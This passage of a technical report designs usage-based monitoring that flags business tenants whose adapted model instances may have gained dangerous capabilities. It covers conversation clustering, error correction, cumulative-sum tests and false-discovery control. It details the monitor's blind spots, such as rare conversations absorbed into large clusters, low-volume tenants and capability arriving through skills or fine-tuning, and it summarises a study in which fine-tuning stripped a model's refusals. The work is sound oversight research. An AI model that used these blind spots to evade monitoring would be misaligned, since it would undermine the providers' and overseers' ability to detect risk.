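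| Customers left out | All business customers | Some with zero-retention agreements |

For research, Anthropic applies an *aggregation threshold*, a minimum number of accounts and conversations that a cluster needs before anyone may see it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of the system's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. A model also checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters and removes any that contain private information.

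These rules would keep the research system from working as a tenant screen. If the vaccine company starts a project unlike anyone else's, its conversations may form their own cluster. Because they all come from one customer, the cluster falls below the minimum number of accounts, and the system deletes it. The system would keep a cluster of activity that many tenants share, but the output would not show which tenants were involved. Research runs have since expanded to include some business use. The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers traffic from customers who use Anthropic's API directly (Anthropic, 2026). The output is still aggregated, so a provider couldn't use it to choose an instance for testing.

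Safety runs keep the small clusters and the link to accounts because their purpose is to find accounts that break the rules. A tenant screen needs both as well. Tamkin and colleagues say that safety runs leave out certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with *zero data retention* (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. A tenant screen would have the same exclusions.

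Anthropic also sells a version that reports to the customer's own administrators, who use it to plan spending and spread useful ways of working. *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes the tool, which analyses a sample of one team's transcripts, groups the work into "workstreams", and lists the spending and common problems for each. An engineer at the website company Wix says that each report there draws on tens of thousands of sessions. Grouping a single large customer's conversations is therefore already routine, although these reports were not designed to look for hazards.

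### What the safety runs found

Clio's clearest successes involved many accounts doing the same thing. In late September 2024, a safety run found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, spread over many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated, concluded that someone was automating the accounts to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts using the same complex prompt. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues note that some of these groups used formats that would have evaded a search for matching text, but Clio could still group them because the summaries of their conversations were similar.

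Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Claude picked out conversations where it had used this ability, and Clio clustered them. According to Anthropic's post announcing Clio (2024), the company was looking for emergent capabilities and harms that pre-launch testing might have missed. Staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts.

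Before the US elections that November, a model answered a yes-or-no question about each conversation to select those about politics or voting, and staff reviewed clusters of the selected conversations. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules prohibited.

The computer-use run is the closest of these to screening for capability, because it started with something new the model could do. But Anthropic had added that capability itself, for all users at once, and knew which conversations to select. A provider monitoring adapted instances would be looking for changes it did not make, in one tenant at a time. Spam networks are easier to find by clustering because they produce large clusters.

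Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. This is because k-means puts each conversation in the nearest cluster. If three conversations about a toxin end up in a cluster with 97 about brewing yeast, Claude will probably name the cluster after brewing. A topical classifier that reads each conversation separately could still catch the three. A provider would therefore benefit from running both, using the classifier for known hazards and the clusters for activities that nobody had listed.

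The researchers also caution that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, since pipeline errors or deliberate evasion could hide it. They treat clusters as leads that need further checking, and at the time of the paper Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone. Clusters are therefore better suited to selecting instances for testing than to suspending accounts.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

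Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups chose the questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group wrote its own facets and settings, and Anthropic then ran the system on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from Claude Code. All the conversations were from free users or individual subscribers, and none were from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

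The researchers received cluster names, descriptions and counts, but did not see any conversations. Anthropic staff had first reviewed this material by hand, editing or removing between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study. Of the clusters that described misuse, they withheld only those that explained how users had got around safeguards. Anthropic could also review the write-ups for accuracy, privacy and confidential or dangerous information, but had no other say over the findings.

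Stanford's researchers found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Early results from Oxford linked warmth from Claude to more positive users, and refusals to users pushing back. The study shows only correlation.

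To measure how much time coding agents save, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared the estimate with the time the task actually took. The sample spanned the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare the periods before and after it. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time, and that Claude's estimates correlate with developers' known completion times from an earlier study. Oxford and METR had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic published these results in August.

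METR's question is the most interesting one for a capability screen because it covers how much work the model accomplished as well as what the work was about. A provider could ask it about each tenant's sessions. If the estimated amount of work rose, the instance might have become more capable, or the customer might just have started giving it larger tasks.

The pilot also showed how easily a badly worded question can mislead. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it suspected a wording error had distorted the descriptions. Anthropic says its own staff normally revise their questions many times over several weeks. Errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the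 underlying conversations, so a provider setting up a tenant screen would need real conversations that it has permission to read.

The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic advises against citing them for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. A screen for agents that had worked without supervision would therefore need its own validation.

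### Counting one tenant's clusters over time

Clustering all tenants' conversations together makes more sense than clustering each tenant's separately. The provider would group all 2 million conversations into about 20,000 clusters, then count how many of each tenant's conversations fall into each one. If tenants were clustered separately, their clusters would have different boundaries, which would make tenants hard to compare. A tenant with 200 conversations a week would also have only two clusters, at the 100 conversations per cluster assumed in the cost estimate. For the combined clustering, the provider would have to process every conversation or draw a sample from each tenant, because a random 5% of all traffic would include only about ten conversations from a tenant of that size.

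Weekly counts can be compared only if the clusters stay the same. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that differences in cluster size can come from randomness in the model's output. Suppose the vaccine company has 30 conversations one week in the cluster about cell and virus cultures. If the next run splits this cluster in two, the company might have 18 conversations about cells and 12 in an apparently new cluster about viruses, even though its work has not changed.

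One remedy is for the provider to run k-means once, save the positions of the centres, and assign each new summary in later weeks to the nearest saved centre. For this to work, the question, the summarising model and the embedding model must all stay the same, since a change in any of them can shift the summaries' positions. Before upgrading a model, the provider can process the same few weeks of conversations with both versions to see how much the counts change. It also has to keep the sampling rule constant. Anthropic has sometimes sampled individual responses, which gives long conversations more weight, and sometimes whole conversations, which weights them equally. Switching between the two could suddenly change a tenant's domain shares.

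The other remedy is to use fixed categories. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic replaced Clio's free clusters with tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Shares of fixed categories can be compared from one period to the next. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic now recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, with free clusters to show what each category contains.

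Usage can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Student holidays caused part of the fall in coursework. In the June edition, Anthropic found that tax-related requests were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The personal share of conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. A provider should therefore compare whole weeks and, once it has enough data, the same season in different years.

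The provider also has to map free clusters to the hazard domains. Claude can read each cluster's description and assign it to biology, cyber, AI research or none of these. The 2024 test with supplied categories involved this kind of assignment. In the O*NET study, researchers also tried assigning whole clusters to tasks and got results similar to those from individual conversations for many questions, such as the relative use of AI in different occupations. The mapping takes little work, since the provider has 20,000 clusters to label instead of 2 million conversations. A person can check the clusters that Claude assigns to a hazard.

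Without the "none of these" option, Claude might put a cluster about bread recipes under biology, because Clio's original instructions required it to choose a parent category for every cluster and the only choices would be hazards. Anthropic warns that Claude will make a judgement whenever a question requires one. For example, if asked about everyone's attitude to running, Claude might decide that a person who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise.

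Cluster names can also overstate how harmful a cluster is, because the naming instructions encourage Claude to be specific about harmful content. A name tends to describe the most worrying conversations, which might be a small minority of the cluster. The provider would do better to base the mapping on a sample of summaries as well as the name. Autonomy is not a topic, so the provider would have to record measures such as the length of unattended runs alongside the clusters.

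Finally, the provider needs a way to notice activities that its saved clusters do not cover. Frozen centres work well for detecting when a tenant takes up an activity that already has a cluster. If a brewery that has only asked about recipes and marketing has 15 conversations about culturing viruses, its count in the virus-culture cluster rises from zero to 15. But if a tenant starts doing something no customer has done before, the system will put those conversations into the nearest existing cluster, and the counts may not look unusual.

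Distances from the cluster centres may still reveal a new kind of use. A summary that fits its cluster badly is far from the centre, so the provider can track how many of each tenant's summaries lie further from their centres than, say, 99% of summaries did when the clusters were made. It can also recluster the summaries every month or quarter and look for clusters whose members came from several old ones or from the edges of one. New products and changes in slang would also produce some such clusters, so someone would have to read the new descriptions and decide which belong to a hazard domain. The provider can then add the new centres to the saved set and check the stored summaries to find which tenant started first.

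## From labelled conversations to a flag on one tenant

Once conversations have labels, the provider can count how many of each tenant's conversations are about biology. The raw count is a poor basis for a flag because it depends on how much the tenant uses the model. Suppose the biology classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, so it catches 90% of biology conversations and wrongly labels 2% of all others as biology. A bank with 20,000 conversations a week, none of them about biology, gets about 400 false biology labels. A small biotech company with 200 conversations a week, half of them about biology, gets about 92 biology labels, less than a quarter of the bank's count.

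A tenant's *domain share* is the fraction of its conversations in one usage domain. The bank's measured biology share is 2% and the biotech company's is 46%. For autonomy, the provider can use the fraction of sessions in which an agent ran unattended for longer than a set time.

Counting by conversation gives a one-line question the same weight as an overnight agent session. The image-sharing company Pinterest has a similar problem when it measures how much rule-breaking content its users see, because one post may have a million views and another none. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) weight each item by its views. A provider could also weight conversations by tokens or tool calls, and track the weighted share alongside the unweighted one.

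### Correcting for labelling errors

As with clustering, labelling errors inflate the measured share of a rare domain. If 1% of a tenant's 10,000 conversations are about biology, the classifier correctly labels 90 of those 100 as biology, but also wrongly labels 198 of the other 9,900. The measured share is then 2.88%, nearly three times the true one, and more than two-thirds of the 288 biology labels are wrong. Catching all 100 biology conversations wouldn't help, because it would raise the measured share to 2.98%.

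If the provider knows the error rates, it can work backwards to the true share. The measured share is the sum of the correct and incorrect labels:

measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

measured = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

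In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 / 0.88, which is 1%. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Pinterest applies it once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. The false-positive rate in the example is about 70% of the measured share, so a provider would need the correction from the start.

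The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. Such a classifier applies the biology label equally often to biology and to other conversations, so its labels carry no information. The formula can also give a negative share. For example, a tenant with one biology label in 100 conversations has a measured share of 1%, below the 2% expected from false positives alone, and a corrected share of −1.1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments were similar, replaced negative results with zero. This is sensible for one tenant, but it would make an average over many small tenants too high.

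A count of zero from a weak classifier does not mean there is nothing to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in customer-facing agents' work. In one test the judge reported no defects, and no correction could recover the true number from that count.

The error rates are estimates, and a small validation set can leave the corrected share too uncertain to be much use. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the specificity came from a validation study with only 32 women who did not have HIV. A provider therefore needs many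 hand-checked conversations that are not about biology. It would need about 3,000 to estimate a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point.

A tenant screen fails most seriously when the classifier's error rates differ between tenants. Suppose a pet-food company's conversations about ingredients and digestion look a little like biology, so the classifier wrongly labels 3% of its non-biology conversations as biology instead of the usual 2%. If the company's true biology share is 1%, its measured share is 3.87%, and the standard correction, which assumes the usual 2%, turns this into 2.1%. A second tenant with a true share of 1.5% and ordinary error rates gets a corrected share of 1.5%, so the screen would rank the pet-food company higher even though its true share is lower.

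Fiedler (2026) found a reversal like this in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. AI judges graded two models' answers to test questions, and Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judges' error rates on only one of them. In one comparison on biology questions, the corrected scores ranked the better model lower with apparent confidence. The bias grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 shrinks, so sharing error rates is riskiest with a weak classifier.

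Measuring error rates separately for each of the hypothetical provider's 10,000 tenants would take 30 million hand-checked conversations. Measuring them for ten industries instead would take 30,000, which is feasible but would miss any differences between tenants in the same industry.

The provider could also apply the correction only to the conversations that a first filter has picked out. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this when estimating how many police crash reports involved a pregnant person. The true rate was near one in a thousand, so even a classifier with very high specificity would have produced more false positives than true cases. Among the reports that passed the filter, the rate was about a thousand times higher, and the correction worked well. In a two-stage monitor, the correction would apply to the conversations that the topic filter passes on, but anything the filter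 misses would stay uncounted.

These errors distort changes in a tenant's share less than they distort the share itself. If the error rates stay constant, the measured change is 0.88 times the true change, whatever the starting share. A true rise from 1% to 4% appears as a rise from 2.88% to 5.52%.

### High, changed or unusual

The provider also has to choose what to compare a share with.

| Reason for a flag | Compared with | Typical unnecessary flag | Typical miss |
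|---|---|---|---|
| The share is high | A fixed limit | A specialist whose work never changes | A rise that stays below the limit |
| The share has changed | The tenant's own past | A short, ordinary project | A slow drift, or a tenant with no history |
| The share is unusual | Similar tenants | A specialist in the wrong group | A change that the whole group makes |

If 60% of a vaccine company's conversations have been about biology since it joined, it exceeds a fixed limit of 10% every week. The first flag may justify a full test, but the fiftieth adds nothing if the company still does the same work. Neither a test for change nor a comparison with other vaccine companies would flag it.

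Tests for change depend on the baseline, the past share that the provider treats as normal. Many monitoring systems use a moving baseline so that old data drops out. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a disease-monitoring system, EARS, that compares the current count with the average of the previous seven periods. EARS raises an alarm when the difference exceeds three times the standard deviation of those seven counts, which measures how much they vary.

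Suppose a tenant's biology share rises by 0.1 percentage points every week, from 1% to 6.2% over a year. Each week the share is 0.4 points above the average of the previous seven weeks, which have a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The difference is always 1.85 standard deviations, so the alarm never sounds. A steady rise ten times as fast would give the same 1.85, because the difference and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large.

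EARS has a second version that leaves the two most recent periods out of its baseline, which raises the figure to 2.8, still too low. A third version adds up the excess over three periods and would catch the drift, at least in data this smooth. Leaving a gap between the baseline and the current value is common. The system in *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* leaves a ten-day gap after a 50-day baseline and filters out suspected outbreaks so they don't become part of the baseline. For slow drift, the safest choice is to keep an additional fixed baseline, such as the tenant's first three months.

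A fixed baseline can mislead if the baseline period was unusual. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) give an example from England in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*. The government set each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals) a target for reducing MRSA infections from its 2003–04 level. Taunton and Somerset happened to have only 23 cases in that baseline year, down from 37 the year before. It had 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years and missed its target each time. Similarly, a tenant whose biologists were on leave during its first month would appear to drift as soon as they came back. Averaging several periods to set the baseline makes this less likely.

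A test for rising shares can miss an increase in biology use when a tenant's total use grows faster. Suppose a tenant has 100 biology conversations out of 2,000 in one month. Six months later, it has opened the model to its sales and legal staff and has 300 out of 12,000. Its biology share has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, although it does three times as much biology as before. The raw number of biology labels would overstate the growth, rising from 128 to 504, because some of the new staff's conversations would be mislabelled as biology. The provider should multiply the corrected share by the total number of conversations and track that estimate as well. Where possible, it could also treat the research department's account as a separate tenant.

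Comparing a tenant with its peers removes changes that affect all of them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes users' requests as shifting considerably over time, and also compares them across user groups and regions. If an influenza outbreak raises the share of conversations about biology at every health insurer, none stands out. But the comparison would also hide a new laboratory tool that half the biotech companies adopted in the same month.

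Similar tenants also differ from one another by more than chance. Suppose pharmaceutical companies have an average biology share of 40%, and one with 2,000 conversations has 50%. Chance alone gives a tenant of that size a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the company appears to be nine standard deviations above average. Spiegelhalter and colleagues add the ordinary spread between organisations to the calculation:

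z = (y − m) / √(s² + τ²)

Here y is the tenant's share, m is the group's average, s is the standard deviation due to chance, and τ is the ordinary spread. If τ is 10 points, z falls from 9 to about 1, and the company looks normal. To keep extreme cases from inflating τ, the method first replaces the highest and lowest scores, for example the top and bottom 10%, with the nearest remaining value.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe three comparisons for monitoring deaths at a hospital trust: with the trust's own past, with the average trust, and with a level at the top of the tolerable range. They tried all three on past records of stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, where investigators later found sustained excess mortality. The first two would have given an alert in the third quarter of 2007 and a stronger alarm two quarters later. A provider could run all three on each tenant and record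 which one caused each flag.

### How many conversations it takes

A provider's ability to detect a change depends mostly on how much the tenant uses the model. Suppose the true share of a tenant's conversations that are about biology rises from 1% to 4%, and the classifier has the same error rates as before.

| Conversations | Expected labels at 1% | Expected labels at 4% | Difference in standard deviations |
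|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 57.6 | 110.4 | 7.1 |

The standard deviation of the number of biology labels is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of conversations and p is the measured share before the change. For 2,000 conversations this is about 7.5 labels, so an increase of 53 is far more than chance would produce. With 50 conversations, a tenant whose use had not changed would get three or more biology labels about 17% of the time. To keep false alarms below 1%, the provider would have to flag a tenant only at six or more labels, which would catch the real rise only about 6% of the time.

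These calculations treat conversations as independent, which they often aren't. One researcher may open thirty conversations about the same failed experiment. If conversations came in batches of ten on the same subject, 2,000 of them would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the difference would shrink from 7.1 standard deviations to 2.2.

Dobi and colleagues report that for many kinds of content, labelling errors and ordinary changes in topic mix cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. Pinterest therefore checks its theoretical detection limits against past fluctuations. A provider can do the same by measuring how much tenants' shares usually vary from week to week.

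### Adding up weak evidence

An average tenant of the hypothetical provider has 200 conversations a week, too few to tell from one week whether its use has drifted. A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, accumulates evidence over several weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes tests of this general kind for monitoring deployed models, and notes that retrieval systems and tools can drift, as can users' requests.

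Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, set out a version for yes-or-no outcomes, which suits biology labels. It works as follows:

1. The provider chooses the normal measured share and the share it wants to detect, here 2.88% and 5.52%.
2. Each biology label adds the logarithm of 5.52/2.88, or 0.651. This is larger when the label is much more likely under the higher share.
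3. Each conversation without the label adds the logarithm of 94.48/97.12, which is −0.028.
4. The provider adds the week's total to the running sum. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to zero.
5. When the sum passes a limit, the tenant gets a flag.

In a week with 200 conversations, the sum rises if there are nine or more biology labels. The next table shows a tenant whose share rises after the second week.

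| Week | Biology labels | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −2.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | +1.95 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 9 | +0.59 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 12 | +2.63 | 5.17 |

A test that looked at each week separately and required three standard deviations would need 13 labels to raise a flag, so it would flag none of these weeks. The running sum passes 5 in the fifth week. Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention 3 and 5 as default limits for an alert and an alarm. Without the reset to zero, the sum could fall below zero during a long quiet period, which would delay detection of a later rise. Because the normal share stays fixed, the running sum can also catch slow drift, though it may take many weeks.

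No simple formula gives the best limit, so Hubig and colleagues set it by simulation. They generated 100,000 artificial sequences in which nothing changed, recorded the highest value each running sum reached, and chose a limit that only the desired fraction exceeded. For a false-alarm probability of 1% over a year, the limit would be the value that 99% of these sequences stayed below. A provider would run the simulation for several sizes of tenant, since a tenant with more conversations has more chances to cross the limit.

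A flag from this test shows that the rate of biology labels has changed, but not why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied the test to newborn babies' health scores, recommends checking the data before any other investigation. At Pinterest, staff respond to an unexpected rise by rerunning the labelling on the same items, and experts examine the items that affected the result most. A provider could do this for a few dollars before spending thousands on a full test. If the checks confirm the labels, the provider still has to decide whether the change in use makes a gain in capability likely.

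### Changes in the whole mix

Separate tests for biology, cyber and autonomy miss changes outside those domains, so a provider can also measure how far a tenant's whole usage mix has moved. One measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's old and new shares. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they share no categories.

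Suppose a tenant's mix changes from 70% coding, 20% writing, 9% customer support and 1% biology to 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%. The differences are 10, 5, 2 and 3 points, so the distance is 0.10. The distance would also be 0.10 if ten points had moved from coding to writing and biology had stayed the same. The measure can therefore detect changes that nobody thought to list, but someone has to check which categories moved before deciding whether the change matters.

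Chance also adds to the distance between two periods, especially when there are many categories. If the provider spread a small tenant's 50 conversations over 20,000 clusters, two weeks of identical work might share almost no clusters, and the distance would be close to 1. The provider should use a few dozen broad categories for this comparison. To measure the effect of chance, it can pool the conversations from both periods, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate the distance each time. The actual distance is evidence of change only if it is larger than nearly all of these.

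Requiring a change to last also removes some false alarms. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) used total variation distance to detect when companies had quietly altered the models behind their services. It counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days, and found eight such changes among 53 services in 23 days. A customer's work may shift over months, whereas replacing a model changes it abruptly, so a usage screen would need a lower threshold and a longer wait.

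### Small tenants

A tenant with 50 conversations a week needs 40 weeks to reach 2,000. Low volume severely limits a cumulative-sum test, as Hubig and colleagues found when they simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant cases a year. When performance really got worse, the test gave no alarm within the year in most runs for the smallest hospitals. At the large hospitals, it caught over 99% of deteriorations when the event was common and the settings were at their loosest.

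The smallest hospitals also had too many false alarms for a rare complication, because a single case was enough to reach the limit. About 15% of them set off an alarm when nothing had changed, even when the researchers had aimed for far fewer. A tenant with only a handful of conversations would have the same problem in a domain that rarely comes up in them.

A provider can improve its estimates for small tenants by using data from similar tenants. This method, called *shrinkage*, moves each tenant's measured share toward the group's average, and moves small tenants furthest. Suppose the group's average measured share is 2.88%, and past data suggests giving this average the weight of 200 conversations. A tenant with five biology labels in 50 conversations has a measured share of 10%. Adding 200 average conversations, with 5.76 biology labels among them, gives 10.76 out of 250, or 4.3%. A tenant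 with 200 biology labels in 2,000 conversations also starts at 10%, but its estimate falls only to 9.4%.

Shrinkage keeps tiny tenants that had one unusual week from filling the top of the provider's list. But it also pulls down the estimate for a small tenant that has turned to biology, so the screen will take longer to flag it. Pooling conversations from 40 small companies has a similar weakness. The combined 2,000 conversations would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 4% across the whole group, but the same rise in a single company would lift the group's true share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

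### Ten thousand tenants at once

The invented provider tests 10,000 tenants in three domains, which makes 30,000 comparisons per round. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 300 of those comparisons will give false flags if hardly any tenants have changed. A full test for each false flag, at the PaperBench price of $9,500, would cost $2.85 million. If the provider ran the screen weekly, it would spend that much every week on tenants whose use had not changed.

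A cumulative-sum test has the same problem. If it gives one false alarm per tenant every 150 weeks on average, 10,000 tenants will produce about 67 false alarms a week in each domain. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) warns that a method that works well on one stream of data may not work when applied unchanged to many.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found the effect in published hospital ratings. The American company HealthGrades gave one star to hospitals in the worst 5% of the range expected by chance and five stars to those in the best 5%. It reported that 10% to 15% of hospitals fell into each group. Since chance alone would put about 5% in each, between a third and a half of the hospitals it gave one or five stars were probably ordinary.

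*False-discovery control* limits the expected fraction of flags that are false. A stricter rule would demand enough evidence to make even one false flag in the whole round unlikely. That would suit a provider that expected no real changes, but a provider with thousands of customers expects many and would miss most of them. The usual procedure for false-discovery control starts by giving each comparison a *p-value*, the probability that a tenant whose use had not changed would produce a result at least as extreme. The provider sorts the 30,000 p-values from smallest to largest. If it accepts 10% false flags, it compares the first with 0.10 × 1/30,000, the second with 0.10 × 2/30,000, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags that comparison and every one before it.

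If this gives 150 flags, the limit at that point is 0.0005. Among 30,000 unchanged comparisons, about 15 would have p-values that small, which is a tenth of the 150. The provider has cut false flags from 300 to about 15, but will miss weaker changes. A tenant with 50 conversations and a normal share of 1% would now need eight biology labels in one week to be flagged, which corresponds to a true biology share of about 16%.

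The English hospital regulator could run about 200,000 cumulative-sum tests at a time. It found that keeping false positives below 10% usually led to a limit near 0.001, and made that a fixed rule because a limit that changed with the data was hard to explain to outsiders. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first looked for errors in the records and differences between patients. Of 85 alerts from this and a similar system in the year to July 2008, they took up 42 with the hospitals.

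If the 10% limit applies to the whole history of monitoring rather than to each round, the evidence required for a flag can also rise over time, so a change that comes late may take very long to detect (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a 2026 survey of the field). *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* proposes measuring errors in relation to how long the monitoring has run. For a tenant screen, applying the limit to each round separately is simpler. False flags then keep accumulating from month to month, but so do the real changes found.

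### Ranking to a fixed budget

A provider that can run ten full tests a week may not need a threshold. It can rank the tenants by the strength of the evidence and test the first ten. The workload is then predictable, and nobody has to decide what false-alarm rate is acceptable. However, the provider will test tenants with weak evidence in a quiet week and make tenants with strong evidence wait in a busy one. Combining the ranking with false-discovery control would let the provider save tests from quiet weeks for busy ones.

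The ranking of tenants depends heavily on the measure. If the provider ranks them by how many standard deviations their shares have moved, the largest tenants will dominate. A tenant with 100,000 conversations whose true biology share rises from 1.0% to 1.2% scores 3.3, while a tenant with 200 conversations that goes from 1% to 4% scores 2.2. Ranking by the size of the rise instead favours small tenants, whose shares fluctuate most.

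*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services for hidden changes to their models. It required a signal to be large both in absolute terms and relative to that service's usual variation. A provider could similarly set a minimum rise, such as two percentage points, and rank the tenants that meet it by a cautious estimate of how much their use has changed.

Hospital inspection provides some evidence on how well such rankings work. In the mid-2000s, the English regulator combined data from many sources to find trusts that might be breaking its standards without admitting it. It inspected the 10% that looked most at risk and a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors overturned a trust's claim to meet a standard in 26% of checks in the high-risk group, twice the 13% in the random group.

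A later system did much worse. It added about 150 unweighted indicators into one risk score for each trust. *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 subsequent inspections. Inspectors judged 39 of the 50 trusts in the high-risk bands (78%) and 43 of the 53 in the low-risk bands (81%) to be performing poorly. Only six of the 13 trusts with the worst rating had been in the highest risk band. This comparison was possible because the regulator had committed to inspecting every trust in that period, whatever its score.

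A provider that tested only the top of its list would never discover that its ranking had failed in this way. It therefore needs an *audit sample*, a random selection of unflagged tenants that also get the full test. If the provider used one of its ten weekly tests for this, after a year it would have about 50 results to compare with those of flagged tenants. Fifty tests are too few to measure a rate of one in several hundred, but if problems were common, they could expose a ranking that did no better than chance. The hospital regulator also used its random inspections to improve the screen: when an inspection found a problem that the data had not predicted, the regulator used the result to help choose the data for the next round.

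## Whether a change in use indicates a gain in capability

A flag shows that a tenant's use of its model has changed, but the provider is looking for instances that have become more capable. The argument for using one to find the other has four premises:

1. A tenant's use reflects the material its instance adapts to.
2. Adapting to a domain raises capability in that domain.
3. The shift in use is visible early enough to act on.
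4. Flagged tenants therefore have more gains than unflagged ones.

The last premise is about averages, so it can be true even if the others fail for many tenants. A provider can check it directly by running full tests. The other three premises help predict which gains a usage screen will find and which it will miss.

### Where the new material comes from

Use and adaptation are most closely linked when an agent writes its own memory. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a security agent that stores lessons from its past attempts to find and exploit software flaws. If a tenant ran such an agent, the provider would label the sessions as cyber, and more of these sessions would add more cyber material to the agent's memory.

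An instance can also adapt to material that doesn't come from its tenant's conversations. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) searched three public marketplaces and counted 7,476 saved skills that deal with finding vulnerabilities. A tenant could install one before having any conversations about security. Fine-tuning data may also look nothing like a tenant's conversations, because the tenant can buy a dataset or have another model generate one.

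Tenants presumably install a skill because they intend to use it, so conversations on its subject should follow. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents relevant skills for 87 tasks, and the agents usually opened them. Once an agent opens a skill, the skill's text becomes part of the conversation, where a classifier can read it. Use therefore tends to reflect imported material too, but only after it has arrived. The provider may have earlier evidence in its own systems, since a fine-tuning job runs on its computers and a new tool can change the tenant's settings.

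### What adaptation does to measured capability

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it tested how far adaptation could raise their dangerous capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

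One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, the researchers also trained it to search the web while answering questions from public and internal datasets. For some questions, it had to find errors that another model had inserted into published laboratory protocols. The researchers tested the model before and after training, using four internal tests and four from SecureBio.

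Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. But most of the overall improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had been trained on data made for that purpose. It scored higher than OpenAI's older model o3 on only one of the internal tests, by one point.

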